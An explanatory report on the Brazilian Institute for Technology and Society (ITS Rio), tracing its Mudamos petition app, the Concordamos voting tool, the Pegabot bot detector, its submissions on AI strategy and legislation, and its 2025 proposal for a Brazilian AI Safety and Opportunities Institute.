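After the legislature threw out 822 paper signatures, the bill was 1,425 short of the minimum without the app's signatures. Counting all 2,184 of those would have put it 759 over. The app's help pages had assured users that their signatures were "totally valid", but this was ITS's legal opinion and not yet settled.

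The dispute went to court. Santos writes that ITS brought the case, but Congresso em Foco's report at the time names the two watchdog groups instead. The court dismissed the case as moot because it found that the legislature had dealt with the bill. The legislature had objected that some signatures lacked a taxpayer number, address or voter number, and that the app did not use ICP-Brasil. The court did not rule on the main legal question, whether electronic signatures count.

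The campaigners delivered another 2,500 signatures in April 2019. Later that year, 12 of the 24 district deputies supported letting the bill proceed, but the legislature had still not examined it, according to Congresso em Foco's *Câmara do Distrito Federal é um dos Legislativos mais caros do país*. One of the 12, Leandro Grass, also introduced a bill, published by the Câmara Legislativa do Distrito Federal, to expressly allow electronic signatures.

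Konopacki and colleagues report that Mudamos became a reference in national discussions of Bill 7574/2017, which would have set rules for electronic signatures. The Chamber had not voted on the bill when they wrote. In December 2019 Brazil's electoral court accepted electronic signatures in principle for founding a party, provided the court first regulated them and had a tool to check them. Santos sees this as a sign that institutions were becoming more open to electronic signatures, though the ruling did not cover popular initiatives.

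### Would easier signing produce more laws?

Spain offers a useful comparison because it has allowed electronic signatures on citizens' bills since 2006. Konopacki and colleagues found that Spaniards started an average of 2.2 campaigns for such bills a year before that reform and about 4 a year between 2006 and 2011. The average for the whole period after the reform was higher, at 8.45, but the researchers attribute part of that rise to the protests that followed the financial crisis. The reform also extended deadlines and reimbursed successful campaigns, so the increase can't be attributed to electronic signing alone.

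The paper counts only two laws from Spanish citizens' bills since the system began, and one of them dates from 1999, before the reform. In Brazil, four of the five bills that gathered enough support became law, despite the use of paper forms. The paper suggests that these bills succeeded partly because they had great popular appeal and legislators had adopted them. The Clean Slate campaigners had also talked to members of Congress while they were still collecting signatures.

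Five bills are too few to prove much, and legislators probably adopted the ones they already expected to pass. Still, the comparison, which ITS's own staff made, weakens the case for Mudamos as a purely technical fix. The staff concluded that electronic signing had to be combined with ways for citizens and legislators to draft bills together, as in João Pessoa.

### From Mudamos to Concordamos

LATINNO's *Mudamos App* reports more than 100,000 downloads, but neither ITS nor the outside accounts give a total number of signers. The 2,184 signatures in the Federal District are the clearest count for a single bill.

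ITS narrowed the app's use within about three years. By May 2020 it had closed the form that let any individual propose a bill and was inviting organised groups to write in instead. When Santos contacted ITS for the third time, it told him that individuals' proposals had attracted less support. The change was a sensible response, but it made the app less open to ordinary citizens with ideas.

It is unclear whether the app still works. Santos cites the signature-checking page as online in December 2022. The Civic Tech Field Guide lists the app as active in an entry last modified in 2024, but a directory listing is weak evidence that people can still use the app to sign bills.

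By 2024 ITS was promoting another tool, Concordamos ("we agree"), which helps groups make decisions by quadratic voting. Each person receives a fixed number of credits to spend across several options. The credits needed for an option equal the square of the votes cast for it, so one vote takes one credit, two take four and three take nine. People can therefore show how strongly they feel, but they get fewer votes in total if they put all their credits on one option.

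In March 2024 ITS Rio's *Chamada Pública Vote com Concordamos* invited organisations to try the tool. ITS offered up to three of them R$4,000 each, plus technical help and access to the code. Each had to hold at least two rounds of voting, survey the participants and write a short report. Those surveys could test ITS's claim that both majorities and minorities come away more satisfied, but the call predates any results. Concordamos is more modest than Mudamos and easier to put into practice, because a group can adopt it for its own decisions without waiting for a legislature to recognise the votes.

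## How did artificial intelligence become part of its work?

ITS took up artificial intelligence (AI) gradually and has treated it as part of its work on rights, democracy and innovation. None of the four research areas listed on its website in July 2026 had AI in its name.

In the 2016 annual report, Lemos set out the themes for the coming year and mentioned AI only as part of "data science", alongside machine learning, in which a program finds patterns in examples instead of following hand-written rules. In the same report, Branco's list of technologies that would soon shape people's lives included Bitcoin, cryptography, algorithms and biotechnology, but not AI.

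ITS was more interested in the data behind these systems. In November 2015 it held a closed two-day meeting in Rio on big data in the Global South, and it explored creating a permanent international network on the subject with India's Centre for Internet and Society. ITS Rio said it was concerned that governments and companies were violating people's privacy while countries in the South had almost no data protection laws. In its 2017 grant, Luminate named algorithmic accountability, which means making those who use automated decision systems explain and answer for the results.

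### The Network of Centers and the Rio symposium

The Network of Centers gave ITS its first large AI project. Research centers founded the network in 2012 at a symposium at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, and by 2017 it had more than seventy participants. Participants share research, teaching and contacts, but the network takes no formal policy positions, so ITS speaks only for itself when it advises legislators.

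Centers in Berlin and Turin held the rotating role of coordinator before ITS. The Global Network of Internet & Society Research Centers' *Roadmap 2017-18* (2017) lists ITS's term as 2017–2018, but ITS Rio dates its two years of leadership from 2016, perhaps counting from the handover.

The roadmap proposed six research topics, with the ethics and governance of AI first and blockchain last. It said that studying how machines' decisions affect people was a task that "could not be more urgent". It noted that Harvard and the MIT Media Lab already had a joint project on the subject, which other centers could join. ITS therefore seems to have moved into AI partly through its American partners, although Lemos had mentioned the subject a year earlier.

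On the network's behalf, ITS and the Berkman Klein Center held a symposium in Rio on AI and inclusion from 8 to 10 November 2017. ITS Rio's *Global Symposium* lists the Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Fund, Canada's International Development Research Centre (IDRC) and the Open Society Foundations as funders. More than 170 people from over 40 countries met at the Museum of Tomorrow, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *IDRC Global Symposium on AI & Inclusion Outputs* (2018). They discussed how AI could widen inequalities if poor communities, women, ethnic minorities or disabled people had less access to it or suffered more of its errors.

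The main product was a set of research questions. The organisers sorted them by stage in the life of an AI system (design, development, deployment and evaluation) and by type of response, such as education, policy or building tools. The largest group concerned basic definitions at the design stage, including how the biases of AI compare with those of people. The Berkman Klein Center attributed this to the academic audience. More practical questions included how to audit algorithms for fairness and how to involve users in designing them.

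Some participants challenged the idea of inclusion, arguing that it puts the burden on excluded groups to fit into systems that others control. They preferred self-determination, under which communities would decide how to develop and use the technology. The organisers also acknowledged that institutions in rich countries dominate research even on the Global South. Their own event was only a partial exception, since it took place in Rio with a Brazilian co-host, but Harvard compiled the results to inform a Canadian funder's research agenda.

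The symposium led to further work. That December, Souza moderated a session on its results at the Internet Governance Forum, an annual United Nations meeting (Digital Watch, *Artificial Intelligence and inclusion*, 2017). One of the speakers in Rio came from a research center at BI Norwegian Business School (Fieseler, *Artificial Intelligence and Inclusion Symposium*, 2017). ITS later formed a partnership on responsible AI with that center and Berkman Klein.

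ITS was less prominent in the network's next large project, *The Ethics of Digitalisation*, which aimed to put ethical principles into practice in areas such as content moderation. The German president's office hosted the launch in August 2020, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *International Dialogue on “The Ethics of Digitalisation” Kicks Off in Berlin* (2020). Digital Asia Hub's *The Ethics of Digitalisation* (2022) lists the project's leaders as Berlin's Humboldt Institute for Internet and Society, Berkman Klein and Digital Asia Hub.

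### Detecting bots

ITS also built software. In March 2018 it launched Pegabot ("catch the bot") with another Brazilian non-profit, the Instituto de Tecnologia & Equidade. The tool estimated how likely a Twitter account was to be a bot, an account run by software. ITS says the European Union sponsored the tool.

A user typed in an account name, and Pegabot returned a percentage. Cerqueira (2020) explains in *Pegabot* that the program assessed how often the account posted, the intervals between posts and the sentiment of the text, among other signs. His own account scored 28%, which he interpreted as a low probability of automation. The tool could check only one account at a time and could not analyse private or suspended ones. ITS published the code so that other developers could inspect and improve it.

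The percentage was an estimate based on behaviour, so it could not prove who or what ran an account. A person who posts constantly can look like a program, and some accounts are only partly automated. The set of tutorials that includes Cerqueira's gives a 95% accuracy figure for a similar tool, Bot Sentinel, but none for Pegabot. ITS presented Pegabot as media education, which was a sensible use for it, but a journalist would have needed more evidence to accuse someone of running a bot.

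A second version used machine learning, with experts judging accounts so that the program could learn from their decisions. NIC.br's *Inteligência Artificial como Ferramenta no Combate à Desinformação em Contextos Eleitorais* (2022), a presentation on AI and election disinformation, lists making the model easier to interpret as another aim. ITS was now using AI as well as studying it, so it had to explain its own system, as it asked others to do.

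### AI in the courts

Brazil's courts have a huge backlog, and the National Council of Justice, which oversees their administration, had allowed 92 courts to develop their own AI models. ITS Rio's *The Future of AI in the Brazilian Judicial System* (2020) describes little apparent coordination among the resulting systems. Columbia University students carried out the study with ITS and the council to map and classify the courts' tools. They proposed that the courts govern these tools jointly, using the electronic case system that many already shared.

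ITS Rio calls this the most comprehensive study of the subject at the time. The council's participation gave the proposal a direct route to the body that could act on it. In *Towards Responsible AI Governance in the Brazilian Judiciary*, Fonseca counts more than 100 AI tools introduced under the council's program since the early 2020s. Some of these tools sort documents or recommend earlier decisions, and Fonseca points to concerns about their transparency and fairness. The study had correctly identified coordination between courts as a problem, but the problem grew and was still unsolved in 2025.

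### Advice on a national strategy

By 2019 ITS was advising federal politicians on AI. That April, Konopacki spoke at a hearing of the Chamber of Deputies' science and technology committee. His slides, *Inteligência artificial, machine learning e deep learning e seus potenciais impactos sociais* (Konopacki, 2019), covered uses of AI in government, insurance and credit. He described modern algorithms as a combination of algorithms and data, which was close to the institute's earlier interest in big data.

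That December the science ministry opened a public consultation on a national AI strategy. ITS drew on its review of 20 foreign strategies in its reply, *Contribuições para a Estratégia Brasileira de Inteligência Artificial* (2020). It found six recurring principles: non-discrimination, transparency, responsibility, privacy, security and public understanding of the technology. ITS recommended that developers use diverse teams and apply such principles from the design stage, instead of correcting harm afterwards.

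Its most specific proposal was to build on Brazil's data protection law, which was due to take effect that August. ITS argued that the law's principles of transparency, security, responsibility and non-discrimination suited AI even when a system used no personal data. It also wanted the strategy to provide for a specialised body to set standards and good practice, an idea from a Berkman Klein study of AI principles. Five years later, ITS proposed an institute with a similar role.

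Much of the submission summarised what other countries had done, which was useful to a ministry starting from scratch but left hard choices unresolved. The Italian strategy, for example, included a warning that people who understand how an algorithm decides may change their behaviour to cheat it. ITS reported this without suggesting how much explanation Brazil should require.

Data Privacy Brasil's *Nota Técnica* (2021) summarises the case against relying on ethics and voluntary rules, which it finds especially common in national AI strategies. Critics argue that this approach assumes harm happens to individuals, who can protect themselves through their choices in a free market. But an unfair hiring system can disadvantage a whole group without any applicant seeing enough to object. The criticism does not name ITS, and ITS did link its principles to a binding data protection law. It still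 applies to the parts of the 2020 submission that relied on principles alone.

### From principles to legislation

ITS took a clearer position in June 2022, when a commission of jurists was drafting an AI law for the Senate. It wrote its submission under the partnership with Berkman Klein and the Norwegian center. In the document, Perrone (2022), in *Contribuição para tomada de subsídios*, ITS made three main recommendations:

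- **Definition.** AI covers many technologies, so a single definition could include ordinary automation or miss something important. ITS favoured the European Union's draft approach at the time, a short definition with a separate list that would be easier to update.
- **Effects.** The law should regulate what AI does to people and concentrate on harms that existing laws do not already cover.
- **Risk.** Stricter duties should apply to more dangerous uses. A chatbot can cause some harm, but live facial recognition in public places can cause much more, and the law might have to ban some uses outright.

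ITS also asked the jurists to consider Brazil's own circumstances. It argued that public services should use AI to include people who had been left out, as well as avoid discrimination. For oversight, it recommended the Marco Civil and the Brazilian Internet Steering Committee as models of cooperation between government, companies, academics and civil society.

In the submission, ITS supported regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test new products under a regulator's supervision and sometimes under relaxed rules. It wanted several regulators to run them together, because one AI product may raise questions about health, privacy and consumer protection at once. ITS returned to the subject with a research group at UERJ in *Consulta Pública ANPD Sandbox Regulatório*, a submission to the national data protection authority on an AI sandbox.

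ITS was not pressing for a quick AI law. The submission recommended an article by Steibel whose title describes Brazilian AI regulation as rushed. He objected to the definition of AI, the rules on liability and the overlap with data protection. Delay also has a drawback, because people affected by automated decisions must rely on older laws in the meantime. A law based on effects would also have difficulty with the systemic harm Data Privacy Brasil raised, since harm spread thinly across many people is hard to detect and prove.

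The jurists' draft became the basis of Bill 2338/2023. The Senate approved the bill in December 2024, and the Chamber of Deputies was still reviewing it when ITS described it in a 2025 report. Under the Senate's version, a national system with a lead authority would audit AI systems, set standards and punish violations. The bill's risk-based approach was close to what ITS had recommended in its 2022 submission, but many others, including European lawmakers, had also promoted it. The submission cannot show how much ITS influenced the bill.

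ITS also took part, with the internet companies' trade association Abranet, in the state consultation behind Goiás's Complementary Law 205 of 2025, which created a policy to encourage AI innovation. Abranet's members have a commercial interest in such rules, so it matters who else took part and whether their comments changed the text.

Public consultation remained the institute's preferred method. *O que queremos da inteligência artificial?* ("What do we want from artificial intelligence?") presented ITS Rio's own consultation as a model for AI policy that others could repeat on a larger scale. ITS Rio held some of the activities with the Instituto Cappra at Campus Party, a technology festival. Cappra's separate forums in ten states had produced about 130 recommendations. As with Mudamos, their effect depended on whether officials adopted them.

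### The proposal for a Brazilian AI institute

In 2025 ITS proposed a new national body, the AI Safety and Opportunities Institute (AISO). It wrote the proposal with support from the Brazilian Center for International Relations (CEBRI), a foreign policy think tank. According to the version on CEBRI's website, Microsoft, a corporate member of CEBRI, paid part of the cost.

The models were the AI safety institutes that governments had set up since the British AI summit of November 2023. These institutes test advanced AI systems, study their risks and advise governments. ITS examined eight of them, in Britain, the United States, Singapore, Canada, Japan, France, the European Union and South Korea, and drew lessons from their work.

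Governments ran these institutes and could quickly change their direction. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and the American institute was under review after the repeal of President Biden's order on AI risks. ITS also found that the institutes focused on safety over fairness and competitiveness, and risked duplicating the work of standards bodies. The institutes needed the cooperation of companies, which knew far more about their own systems than the institutes did.

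Two of the eight bodies differed from the rest. The European Union's AI Office helps enforce a binding law, and France had only just announced its institute. Conclusions about all eight therefore rest mainly on the other six, most of which were less than two years old.

ITS answered these problems with six features:

| Feature | Problem it is meant to address |
|---|---|
| Independent governance by several sectors | One government or company could take control |
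| Leadership by technical experts | Expertise is scarce and costly for each organisation to acquire alone |
| Advisory role | Regulators and companies need technical evidence |
| Shared methods | Developing new tests from scratch is slow and expensive |
| National and international cooperation | Many organisations already work in the field |
| Focus on the common good | Private interests could shape the agenda |

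Independence would be the hardest to achieve. Government officials would find it difficult to formally join an independent center, while a government body would find it harder to raise money elsewhere. ITS described both options without choosing one. People it consulted suggested public, private or mixed funding. The proposal has no budget of its own, but it lists more than £50 million a year for the British institute and S$10 million a year for Singapore's.

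AISO would have three functions. It would do research, including safety tests of AI models and studies of useful applications. Through "guided practices", it would publish technical guidelines and adapt existing tests for others to use. It would also connect Brazilian organisations with one another and with institutes abroad.

The first two functions would go well beyond what ITS has done. Technical safety research includes testing whether a model can help with a cyberattack and finding ways to make it behave as its developers intend. ITS has mostly studied AI's effects on rights, inclusion and public institutions, and how the law should respond. Pegabot was technical work, but it was built to detect automated accounts, not test the safety of AI models. AISO would need engineers and computer scientists from outside ITS.

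### Why advise, and why "opportunities"?

ITS wanted AISO to advise rather than regulate because other bodies already had, or would soon have, the power to regulate. Bill 2338 would create an authority to enforce AI rules, the data protection authority handles personal data, and the metrology institute Inmetro sets technical standards. AISO would support them with evidence, and following its advice would be voluntary. Companies might also share information more readily with a body that could not fine them.

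The weakness is that they could also refuse to share it or ignore the advice. Microsoft's funding makes the choice worth examining, because a large AI company has an interest in whether new institutions can impose rules. But most of the foreign institutes had no regulatory powers either, and ITS assumed that a separate regulator would exist. If Congress did not create one, an advisory institute would leave a much larger gap in regulation.

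The word "opportunities" reflects a change in international politics. ITS contrasted the first AI summits, which focused on risk, with the Paris summit of February 2025, where leaders emphasized investment, innovation and energy. It argued that Brazil should help people and companies benefit from AI as well as protect them from it. Celina Bottino, ITS's projects director, saw an advantage in Brazil's clean energy, which could power AI data centers.

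In explaining the change, ITS cited growing concern that talk of existential threats overestimated the risks of AI. The shift in Paris is evidence that governments' priorities had changed, but not that the risks were smaller. A combined mandate also creates a practical problem, because an institute that promotes AI may be reluctant to publish a test result that discourages people from using it. ITS did not explain how AISO would handle such a conflict.

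Some of the people ITS consulted had a similar concern. ITS discussed the draft with more than 40 members of the Network of Centers in Paris in February 2025, and with more than 25 Brazilian participants the following month. One conclusion was that AISO should keep to safety and risk, especially "red lines" that AI should never cross, such as mass surveillance. Others wanted Brazil to produce technology instead of only buying it, which supports the broader mandate. Participants also suggested building on Inmetro, and warned that AISO could overlap with a national center for algorithmic transparency already in the government's AI plan.

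Both meetings were closed, and participants could repeat what they heard but not reveal who had said it. This may have helped officials speak freely, but the meetings were far less open than the Marco Civil consultation. CEBRI's *Artificial Intelligence Safety & Opportunities Institute (AISO) in Brazil*, which announced the Brasília meeting, included civil society among the intended participants. Yet according to the final account, two-thirds of the participants came from government and the rest from companies and universities. The absence of civil society was a significant omission for an institute meant to represent several sectors.

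ITS posted the proposal on its site on 18 September 2025 (ITS Rio, *An AI Safety and Opportunities Institute for Brazil*, 2025). Bottino sent it to the Network of Centers and invited institutions in other countries to collaborate on similar models. There is no sign that Brazil had created AISO by late 2026, or that any government body had agreed to host or fund it.
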